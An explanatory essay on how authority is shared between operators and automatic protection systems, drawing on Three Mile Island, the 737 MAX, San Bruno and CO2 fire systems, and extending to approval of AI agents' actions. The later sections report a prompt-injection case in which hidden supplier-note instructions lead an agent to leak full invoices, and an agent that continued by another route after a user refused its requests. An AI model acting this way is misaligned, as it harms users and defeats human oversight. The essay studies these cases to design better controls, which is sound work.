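This test fails if the signal is false. A thermometer stuck at 140 °C keeps indicating danger no matter how cool the reactor is, so the operator could not stop the quench.

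WENRA's requirements for existing reactors present the same difficulty. Designers must make it unlikely that operators will defeat the protection system, but the system must not prevent operators from taking correct actions. These requirements are hard to meet together because operators who have an override switch may use it when they shouldn't.

### Running to completion

IEEE 603, an American engineering standard for nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to finish once it has begun. NRC reviewers therefore look for "seal-in" features, which keep the command active after the original signal ends.

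Suppose the imaginary reactor's quench valve opens at 135 °C and the first liquid cools the contents to 134 °C. Without a seal-in, the valve would close again with most of the liquid still in the tank, even though the reaction might not be under control. A seal-in keeps the valve open so that the whole charge enters the reactor.

Designers must also define when the action is complete. In reviewing a NuScale reactor design, NRC staff accepted that a safety function is complete when all the equipment has reached its emergency position and plant conditions are stable. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, called in *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* for manually started actions to go to completion as well.

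IEEE 603 required an operator to act deliberately to return the system to normal after a protective action, and some voters on the 1980 edition asked whether this ruled out ending the action automatically. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, explains that the committee changed the text to separate control of the action, which includes ending it, from the return to normal. On the imaginary reactor, the quench valve could close by itself when the tank was empty, but an operator would have to reset the system before production resumed.

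### When a regulator would allow an override

ONR says that overrides should not be available as part of safety systems. It calls them potentially very dangerous because their safety usually depends on an operator understanding the situation correctly. Other people in the plant may also not realise that the protection has gone. ONR nevertheless gives its inspectors five conditions for judging any override a company proposes:

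- Nobody should be able to override a system that stops the nuclear chain reaction or keeps it stopped.
- Interlocks should block the override whenever the plant's state or signals would make it dangerous.
- An override of cooling, or of equipment that contains radioactive material, should be possible only if the company has shown that nothing else would avoid more severe consequences.
- The override should affect only the functions that need it.
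- Inspectors should assess the operating procedures, because nothing else controls how people use the override.

The isolation condenser at Fukushima Unit 1 fits the condition about more severe consequences. Its valves closed to contain a leak that did not exist, and reopening them was a way to restore cooling.

ONR's ban is absolute only for stopping the chain reaction. American guidance on equipment failure makes a similar distinction. The NRC expects the part of the system that shuts down the reactor to fail in the tripped state. For many other safety functions, such as emergency valves and pumps, it accepts designs in which a failure leaves the equipment in its existing state. Unlike stopping the chain reaction, which is almost always right, starting or stopping this equipment can sometimes be wrong.

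### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back an automatic injection of cooling water that the reactor needed. The accident began when pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor.

| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| A few seconds | Pressure rises and a relief valve opens, as designed |
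| 8 seconds | The reactor trips |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically, at about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to below 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor's cooling system begins to boil |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve, which ends the leak |
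| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restore full injection, but only for 18 minutes |

Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. The operators saw the water level in the tank rise and concluded that there was too much water. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A light on the control panel showed that the relief valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

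The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* estimates that after the cutback, about 800 gallons a minute were leaving the cooling system and 50 were entering. The outflow cannot have stayed that high for long, because the system lost a total of about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute, which was still far more than the pumps were replacing.

The reactor partly melted. The NRC reports no detectable health effects from the small release of radioactivity. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the plant. The commission concluded that the injection would have prevented the damage if the operators had not cut it back, even with the relief valve stuck open.

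Operators had already made the same mistake at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators interfered with the injection. The plant was at only 9 percent power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. According to the Kemeny Commission, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the reactor core. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what operators should do.

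Three Mile Island also had a problem resembling a forgotten bypass. Two valves that should have been open were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Technicians had closed them for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. An operator found and opened them after eight minutes. The override caused the damage, and the delay in opening the valves made no significant difference to the outcome.

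### New rules for stopping the injection

Soon after the accident, an NRC bulletin told operators not to override automatic safety equipment "without careful review of plant conditions". The operators at Three Mile Island could have believed they had met that standard. On 14 April, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) replaced that standard for Westinghouse reactors, allowing operators to override the equipment only if leaving it on would make the plant unsafe.

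The bulletin also set measurable conditions. If low pressure had started the high-pressure injection, it had to continue until one of these was true:

- Both low-pressure injection pumps had been delivering enough water for at least 20 minutes to keep the plant stable.
- The high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water throughout the main cooling pipes was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point.

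If the water later came within 50 °F of boiling, operators had to restart the injection. At Three Mile Island, operators cut the injection back after about two and a half minutes, and the water was boiling a minute later. Either the 20-minute minimum or the temperature test would have required them to leave the injection on.

The NRC also changed the rule for starting injection. Some Westinghouse plants started it automatically only if pressure and pressurizer level were both low. In an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, the rising level would have blocked the start. The NRC told these plants to start injection on low pressure alone, which removed a condition that could have prevented a necessary action.

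However, leaving the injection on can be harmful. At Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, low pressure in a steam pipe started an unnecessary injection when the reactor's cooling water was at 403 °F (206 °C). The injected water was at 61 °F (16 °C), and the sudden cold stressed the metal nozzles through which the water entered. According to the NRC, the operators limited the injection to between 2 and 4.5 minutes. The manufacturer had said that the nozzles could withstand 50 such injections, but Salem was having an unexpectedly large number of them.

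At the reported pressure, water boils at nearly 600 °F, so the water at Salem was almost 200 °F below boiling. The temperature test therefore distinguishes Salem from Three Mile Island, but the 20-minute minimum does not. If that minimum had applied at Salem, the cold water would have flowed at least four times as long as it did. The bulletin allowed for such cases by letting operators stop an injection that threatened the reactor vessel.

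### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX airliner with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. At such an angle, the wings can lose lift, which is called a stall. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

MCAS tilted the horizontal tail for up to about nine seconds at a time. Pilots could interrupt it and reverse the movement with switches under their thumbs. But if the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. They could stop it for good with two cutout switches, but these also disconnected the motor that the thumb switches controlled. The pilots then had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

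On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high, which caused the automated system MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual. The previous evening, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, stopped MCAS with the cutout switches and landed safely, so pilots could overcome the failure in some conditions.

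After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots about the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019. Their flight lasted about six minutes:

- A little over a minute after take-off, MCAS began pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading.
- About half a minute later, after it had acted twice, the pilots used the cutout switches. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn.
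- Some two and a half minutes after that, the motor had power again and the pilots briefly used the thumb switches. MCAS acted once more.
- The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and respond within about four seconds, whereas British nuclear designers allow operators 30 minutes to respond.

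These crews could stop MCAS briefly with the thumb switches or shut it off with the cutout switches, but the cutout switches also cut power to the motor they needed to undo what MCAS had done. An override may therefore need two separate controls, one that keeps the automatic action from starting again and another that reverses its effects.

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and never so strongly that pilots cannot counter it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator.

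Comparing the sensors is a form of 2oo2 voting, in which both must agree before the system acts, so MCAS will more often fail to activate when it is needed. This trade-off was reasonable because a pilot can usually recover from a missed activation but may not recover from repeated false ones.

### The one-way rule

Three Mile Island supports a simple rule for sharing authority between an operator and an automatic system. Either may start an emergency action even if the other has detected no danger, and neither may block or cancel an action the other has started.

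The operator and the machine in effect form a one-out-of-two (1oo2) voting system, in which either can trigger the action alone. They will rarely both fail to act when action is needed, but every false trip by either of them goes ahead.

The rule therefore assumes that the tripped state is safer than continuing, or at least that a needless trip does little harm. The assumption is true for stopping the reactor's feed, unless the cold feed is carrying heat away. It is false for venting toxic gas, because the gas can kill people. It was also false for MCAS, because pushing the nose down protects against a stall but not against hitting the ground.

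We can calculate how good an operator must be before a right to block does more good than harm. C_F is again the harm of a needless action and C_M the extra harm of a missed one. Let N be the number of false trips for every real one. Suppose that the operator would block a fraction *a* of the false trips and a fraction *b* of the real ones. For each real trip, the right to block saves N × *a* × C_F and costs *b* × C_M. It is worthwhile when:

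*a* / *b* > C_M / (N × C_F)

The ratio *a* / *b* measures how well the operator tells false trips from real ones. An operator who blocks 90 percent of false trips and 10 percent of real ones has a ratio of 9. This table uses the earlier costs for the imaginary reactor and assumes one real demand a century. The single channel trips falsely once in 20 years, and the 2oo3 system once in 400.

| Action | Ratio needed with one channel | Ratio needed with 2oo3 |
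|---|---|---|
| Stop the feed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Vent the reactor | 3.8 | 76 |
| Vent with the wind blowing towards a school | 0.2 | 4 |

An operator with a ratio of 9 should not be able to block a feed trip under either arrangement. The same operator should be able to block a vent triggered by one channel. With 2oo3 voting, where four trips in five are real, the operator should be able to block the vent only when the wind is blowing towards the school. Better sensors therefore weaken the case for an override but do not remove it where a false trip would be very harmful.

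The ratio also depends on what information the operator has. An operator who sees only the reading that caused the trip cannot tell a false trip from a real one, and so blocks both equally often. That gives a ratio of 1, which is too low for everything in the table except the single-channel vent near the school. That vent should not open automatically at all, because its trips are too likely to be false.

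The calculation assumes that the operator acts before any harm is done. Once the quench liquid has entered the reactor, the batch is ruined. Stopping halfway saves almost nothing and may leave the reaction running, so the quench should run to completion. But a vent keeps releasing gas until it is closed, so closing it after a false trip can still protect people.

If the company shared authority between an operator and an AI agent, it could safely apply the one-way rule to the feed valve. Either could stop the feed, and neither could cancel the other's decision until the normal reset. If the company applied the same rule to the vent, a mistake by either one would release the gas, and the other could not stop the release.

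### Should the machine have the last word?

Some engineers want to take the final decision away from operators. In *Safety Standards Must Be Made Simpler*, Lipták (2015) proposes a top layer of protection that nobody can switch off or overrule. It would have its own sensors and no internet connection, and would shut down the plant automatically once conditions became dangerous enough. In the layer below, operators could make changes only with written approval from the plant's engineers.

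Lipták argues that human error is the leading cause of industrial accidents. He sees the choice as between "panicked rookie operators running around in the dark at 2AM" and professional engineers who have spent months working out what should happen in each emergency.

Three Mile Island is good evidence for this view because the initial upset would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency injection alone. Lipták gives a different reason, that operators poured water into the air supply for the instruments. Water did get into an air system and probably caused the upset by stopping the first pumps, but it apparently leaked in through a faulty valve.

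But engineers and managers had shaped the operators' mistake long before that night. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have stayed relatively insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on, but it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and a confusing control room, among other failings. The operators were following what they had been taught about the pressurizer, and other people had had plenty of time to reconsider that lesson, especially after Davis-Besse.

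The 737 MAX is harder for Lipták to explain. Professional engineers had years to consider MCAS, yet they connected it to a single sensor. If people cannot override a machine, its designers have made the final decision in advance, and their mistakes recur wherever the same conditions arise. Lipták's separate sensors would make such a mistake less likely, but they could also fail or measure the wrong thing.

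Lipták's top layer also depends on the system being able to shut down safely. His examples of human error include pilots who landed at the wrong speed, but an aircraft in flight cannot shut down and wait for help. On the imaginary reactor, a layer that nobody can overrule is well suited to a valve that stops the feed, but not to a vent that releases toxic gas.

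## Asking a human to confirm before the machine acts

In a confirmation scheme, a machine that detects a danger asks a person to approve the emergency action and waits for an answer. An override comes later, after the machine has decided to act. Confirmation is one of three ways to involve a person in an automatic action. These three ways match three steps on a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 and that Inagaki (2003) reproduces in *Adaptive Automation*.

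| Arrangement | Level | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmation:** the machine acts only if a person approves | 5 | Nothing |
| **Countdown:** the machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time | 6 | The machine acts when the time runs out |
| **Act and report:** the machine acts, then tells people | 7 | The machine has already acted |

Some combat aircraft use a countdown to avoid hitting the ground. The computer sounds a "pull-up" warning, and if the pilot does nothing, it takes control and climbs.

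A countdown gives people a real choice only if it lasts long enough. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, points out that a car's emergency braking system completes its work within a few seconds. A driver can hardly notice the braking, judge it and intervene in that time, so a countdown that short is effectively the same as the system acting first and telling the driver afterward.

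### Approval puts the human in series

Suppose the trip on the imaginary reactor has a PFD of 0.01, and that the operator's approval comes too late or not at all one time in ten. If the trip has to wait for approval, the protection works only when both the trip and the operator do:

combined PFD = 1 − (0.99 × 0.9) = 0.109

With operator confirmation, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 11 times that of the trip alone, which is too high for even the lowest safety integrity level. Better equipment barely helps, because the operator would still fail on one demand in ten even if the trip were perfect. A combined PFD of 0.02 would require the operator to fail only one time in 100, a figure that HSE accepts only where the company has taken exceptional care.

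The same operator improves the protection if the automatic trip can still act without confirmation and the operator has a separate trip button. The combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then 0.001, provided the trip and the operator fail independently.

Confirmation is a form of 2oo2 voting, so its only benefit is stopping false trips. Whether that outweighs the missed demands depends partly on what happens when the operator doesn't answer. For the reactor's vent, suppose the operator fails to answer one time in ten and, when they do answer, stops 90 percent of false trips but also 5 percent of real ones.

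- **With confirmation**, 14.5 percent of the real trips fail to happen (the 10 percent without an answer, plus 5 percent of the rest), and 9 percent of the false ones go ahead.
- **With a countdown**, 4.5 percent of the real trips fail to happen, and 19 percent of the false ones go ahead.
- **With act and report**, every trip goes ahead.

This table uses the earlier death tolls and rates of false trips. It gives the average number of avoidable deaths for each real demand, and the lowest figure in each row is the best arrangement:

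| What triggers the vent | Confirmation | Countdown | Act and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| One channel, wind towards a school | 6.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 2oo3 voting | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2oo3 voting, wind towards a school | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Each arrangement is best under some conditions. Confirmation is best only when a needless release would be very harmful and most of the signals are false. When the sensors are good and the wind is blowing away from the school, asking anyone first leads to more deaths. The countdown does well in intermediate cases because it lets an alert operator stop a mistake without making the neighbours' safety depend on the operator being there. The figures are based on a countdown short enough that venting does not come too late.

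### Who should decide a rejected take-off?

Designers of aircraft and control rooms often follow human-centred automation, the principle that a person always has the final authority. Inagaki tested the principle on a decision that pilots have one or two seconds to make.

If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and return to land. The rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise to continue. In the second or two available, the pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to slow the aircraft if stopping. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

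Inagaki calculated the expected loss from each choice once an alert has sounded, allowing for false alerts, pilots who are unsure what is wrong, and late decisions. The analysis concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
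- In between, the answer depends on the situation.

A moment's hesitation costs little while the aircraft is slow. Near V1 it can leave too little runway to stop.

A pilot could keep authority throughout if the cockpit display gave more direct help. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with the new display alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

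Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied a problem closer to the imaginary reactor, in which people managed faults in a simulated industrial process with automation that varied in its authority and the reliability of its advice. Inagaki's *Supervisory Control and Decision Making* cites the experiment as confirming that shifting authority with the situation works when time is short. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, cite it for the finding that a machine's reliability is a main factor in how much people trust it.

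The same three researchers looked at trust more closely in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999). Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when it was right but the person disagreed with it. When the automation acted without letting anyone intervene, people kept trusting it if it was completely reliable, but tended to trust it less if it was only very reliable. An operator who has lost trust this way may start refusing correct requests.

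Simulations also support giving the machine more authority in some emergencies. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled a crew shutting off the flow in a pipe after a tube broke in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Of the options they compared, including confirmation, the countdown had the shortest expected completion time, and act and report put the least mental load on the crew.

Inagaki also argues more generally that forbidding the higher levels of automation cannot improve the result and may make it worse, because a designer who may use all ten levels can still choose one of the lower five whenever that is best. This is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the designer has accounted for every disadvantage. Inagaki accepts that people may misunderstand a machine whose authority changes and be surprised by what it does. A pilot who must remember at which speeds the computer is in charge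 may make mistakes that a simple, fixed rule would prevent.

### Waiting to be asked

A person who is used to being asked may also stop watching for problems. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, put 20 students in a driving simulator with a cruise control that followed the car in front. When that car braked too hard for the system to cope, the driver had to brake. Before they had any alerts, drivers took an average of 1.62 seconds to do so. After a run of correct alerts, they took 1.29 seconds. When the alert then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than before they had alerts.

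Drivers became more watchful after the missed alert, but their ratings of the system soon recovered, and the researchers concluded that cars need a technical backup. Control rooms may have the same problem. The 0.001 probability of failure on demand for an operator with a separate button is based on an operator who is watching the reactor, but an operator who has learned to wait for the machine's request may not be watching it.

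### How well people review AI agents' requests

Many AI agents already ask for approval before they delete files, spend money or send messages, but the request often doesn't show the hazard. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing on the screen reveals the mistake.

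In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
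| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of rearranging that information is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points in favor of rearranging, but the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

The reviewers also became stricter about harmless requests. On every screen, they refused unsafe requests at between five and six times the rate of harmless ones. This is the ratio *a* / *b* from the earlier calculation about blocking trips, and a value above five would justify letting someone block the reactor's single-channel vent but not its feed trip. Refusing a harmless request is a nuisance in an office, but in an emergency it is a missed demand. Even with the best screen, and without the pressure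 of a real upset, these reviewers refused 14 percent of the harmless requests.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached and spent about eight seconds on each decision. About a third of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, although nobody had asked it to.

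Another group could set rules in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group received fewer confirmation requests, but the share it blocked of actions they had not asked for was about 20 percentage points lower. The rules were seldom the direct cause. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision to the moment when they would think about it least, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Part of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

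Frequent requests weaken human review. Software workers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by switching on a mode that stops the agent from asking. In 31, the prompt had lacked information the user needed, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

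An automatic check can sometimes do better than a reviewer. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and blocks any action that would break the user's instructions or whose history is incomplete. With one agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. The monitor, like the interlock that could have kept the door shut at Sterigenics, works only where somebody can state the forbidden outcome in advance.

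### Pipeline valves after San Bruno

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) burst under a neighbourhood in San Bruno, California. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Gas kept feeding the fire for 95 minutes because workers had to travel to the valves and close them by hand.

Two kinds of valve could have stopped the gas sooner. An automatic shut-off valve closes by itself, for instance when the pressure drops quickly, and reports afterward. A remotely operated valve closes when someone in a control room sends the command, so a human confirms the action first.

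The usual objection to automatic valves is that they may close when the pipe is intact. Pressure can drop on a cold morning because many people turn on the heating, and a false closure would cut off the gas when they need it most. Reopening the valve takes minutes, but technicians may then have to visit every home to relight appliances safely. If 100 technicians each manage five homes an hour, 10,000 homes take 20 hours. A frail person in an unheated house could suffer permanent harm in that time.

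Before the San Bruno rupture, electrical work at a PG&E terminal produced false low-pressure readings. Control valves responded by opening fully, which raised the pressure in the line. An automatic shut-off valve that relied on the same readings might have closed before the line had ruptured.

PG&E had argued in a 2006 memo that neither kind of valve would do much for safety, since most of the damage from a burst pipe happens in the first 30 seconds. No valve could have saved the people caught in the first fireball, but the National Transportation Safety Board concluded after investigating that the long delay had made the damage worse and increased the danger to residents and firefighters.

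This timing favours confirmation. If most of the harm comes either in the first half-minute or over the following hour and a half, a human controller who takes five minutes to check does only a little worse than an automatic valve and much better than a worker who closes the valve by hand. The controller can also compare pressures at neighbouring stations and take calls from people who have seen the fire.

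The US pipeline regulator's 2022 rule lets operators choose between automatic valves, remotely operated valves or an equivalent. It requires one of these on most new gas transmission lines at least six inches wide, and on long replaced sections. Operators must close the valves as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The 30 minutes do not include the time it takes to recognise the rupture, which is when confirmation is most likely to go wrong. Older pipes, such as the one at San Bruno, do not need the new valves until the operator replaces enough of the line.

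The choice between an automatic valve and a remotely operated one should depend on who loses gas if the valve closes by mistake. If other pipelines can supply the same homes, a false closure does little harm and the valve can be automatic. If one pipeline heats a whole town in winter, a remotely operated valve is easier to defend, provided the human controllers have clear authority to close it without calling a manager first.

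### Carbon dioxide in an occupied room

Some fire suppression systems fill a room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire. The US Environmental Protection Agency's review *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* gives 34 percent as the minimum concentration for this use. Above 17 percent, the gas can make people unconscious and kill them within a minute. A needless discharge can therefore be deadly, as can a fire in an engine room or beside a fuel tank.

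The American standard for these systems, NFPA 12, does not ban them from occupied rooms. It relies on other safeguards:

- **A pre-discharge alarm and a delay.** The alarm sounds when the system detects a fire, and the gas is held back long enough for people to get out.
- **A lock-out.** This prevents any discharge, accidental or deliberate, while people who do not know the system are in the room.

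The delay before a gas fire system discharges is there to give people time to leave, and nobody has to judge whether the fire is real. Some systems add an abort switch, which lets someone hold off the discharge if they think the fire isn't real. On a common type, the countdown pauses only while someone holds the button down, and resumes if they faint or run. This keeps a forgotten switch from disabling the system, but the person holding the button has to stay in a room that everyone should be leaving.

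In some places there is no time to ask a human to confirm. The EPA reports that a typical aluminium plant has about one fire a week in its rolling mills. Many systems in the metal industry start releasing extinguishing gas close to the machinery less than five seconds after activation.

*Examining the Risks of Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (Skaggs, 1998) reports 11 incidents between 1940 and 1975 that killed 90 people, and 40 later incidents that killed 56 and injured 85. Of the 90 earlier deaths, 43 occurred when United Air Lines Flight 624 crashed in Pennsylvania in 1948 after its crew released carbon dioxide into a cargo hold. Investigators concluded that the fire warning had been false and that the gas had reached the cockpit and incapacitated the crew. The crew had decided to release the gas themselves, but they had no better information than the faulty detector provided.

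Most of the later accidents had nothing to do with a decision about a fire. Skaggs lists causes for 37 of them:

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Maintenance or repair of the carbon dioxide system | 14 |
| Other maintenance nearby | 12 |
| An operator released the gas instead of activating another system | 3 |
| Testing or training | 3 |
| Discharge during a fire | 3 |
| A faulty part | 2 |

Some workers set off the gas by stepping or falling on part of the system. Requiring approval before an automatic discharge would not have helped them, but a lock-out that physically blocked the gas could have. The danger has persisted. According to WorkBoat, a US Coast Guard safety alert warns that accidental releases have killed crew members, technicians and inspectors.

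These figures are not enough to decide how hard it should be to release the gas. Skaggs notes that they leave out people who died in fires because someone deliberately held the gas back, knowing that it would kill anyone still inside. They also leave out the people the systems saved. A lock-out carries a similar risk, because a fire that starts during maintenance gets no gas until somebody has checked that the room is empty and removed the lock.

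### When confirmation adds safety

Confirmation can make an irreversible action safer only if the person has enough time to answer, even when they are slower than usual. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the best screen took a median of 33 seconds, so about half of the decisions took longer, and those reviewers were already looking at the request. The imaginary reactor has five minutes between the trip point and the runaway. A company that wanted a human to approve the vent would have to subtract the time it takes to see whether the quench is working, then test how many operators could decide in the remaining time.

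The person also needs information that the machine lacks, or that reaches them by another route. The crew of Flight 624 had only the warning light. A pipeline controller may get phone calls from people on the street, and a ship's engineer can count the people who have come out of the engine room. For the reactor, as with bypass requests, some of the evidence should reach the reviewer without passing through the AI agent.

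Finally, the person must be ready to refuse. Someone who approves every request adds delay and another chance of failure without stopping any false trips. A company can measure this by mixing false requests into drills and counting how often the reviewer approves a false request or refuses a valid one. It needs both counts because a reviewer who refuses everything would also catch every false request. Drills matter most where real demands are rare. Where one is expected only once a century, operators have no other way to learn to recognize a request they should approve.

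A refusal also has to stop the action. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route. On the reactor, the vent valve should therefore have no power until a human approves, so that no other command from the agent can open it.

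## How an AI agent differs from a fixed trip

The fixed trip on the imaginary reactor compares one temperature with one limit. An engineer can read its specification, feed in a false reading of 140 °C and check that the valve closes. An AI agent that weighs the temperature trend, the stirrer load and the maintenance log may detect a danger that the trip would miss. But nobody can list everything the agent will do, so its failure rate is much harder to estimate.

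### Dependability and dependence

ONR traces many of its disputes with plant owners to confusion between dependability and dependence. Dependability is how far people could rely on a system, and dependence is how far they do. The two should be equal only if somebody knows the system's true reliability. Otherwise, dependence should be lower by a safety margin. The less anyone knows about the system, the larger that margin needs to be.

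Suppose the engineers' best estimate is that the agent misses 5 percent of demands. The company could still design the reactor so that the overall risk would be acceptable even if the agent missed 30 percent. It would then be relying on the agent too much only if the true miss rate were more than six times the estimate.

Owners object that nobody would use such systems if they really failed so often. ONR agrees, but says it is assessing the particular system that protects against the hazard, not the average one. That system may be a "rogue", far less reliable than others of its type. If it failed and an accident followed, it would be little comfort that 99 similar systems had worked.

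### The limit for complex protection

ONR normally credits a safety system that uses complex technology with a PFD of only about 0.1, which it interprets as 0.3. A PFD of 0.3 cuts the risk by a factor of about three, too little for even the lowest safety integrity level. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) explains that a company has to make a special case for any claim better than the limit, and that ONR uses 0.3 so that a claim of about 0.1 clearly needs one.

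The concern is whether people can understand what the system will do, and a computer can be simple enough for that. A program that reads a temperature, compares it with a stored limit and sets an output is easy to follow. Few engineers could explain every detail of the chip that runs it, or how a wire conducts electricity, but long experience justifies confidence in both, provided that the manufacturer has not changed the chip.

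Engineers know roughly how the times to failure of a simple wired trip are distributed, and a proof test will find most of its hidden faults. ONR considers that distribution completely unknown for complex software. Periodic tests find random hardware faults but not software mistakes, which are present from the start and have no effect until a particular input triggers them.

To earn more credit, a company needs two kinds of evidence. It must show "production excellence", meaning that it developed the software to recognised standards, checked each stage against the one before and tested every function. A team independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. If that team finds many faults, ONR expects the company to correct them and re-examine how it produced the software. Even with good evidence of both kinds, ONR considers a PFD of 0.0001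 the lowest that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system.

Other regulators take a similar view. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a set of common positions from 11 regulators and technical organisations, calls for extreme caution about any claimed probability of failure below 0.0001. Its positions still apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning.

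### What changes with a learned model

Production excellence depends on comparing the software with a specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, says that current AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour. These applications also reach decisions in ways that are hard to inspect.

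ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reaches similar conclusions. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In machine learning, the choice of training data takes the place of a written specification. Engineers can check the code that runs a model in the usual way, but the model's behaviour comes from learned numbers that are often too complex for anyone to verify.

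The usual formula for the probability of a hidden fault, λ × T / 2, assumes that faults develop at a rate λ during the time T between tests, as when a valve that worked in January sticks in June. It does not apply to an AI agent, because a model does not wear out between tests. An agent fails when the plant gets into a situation the model handles badly, and a test of some other situation will not reveal the problem.

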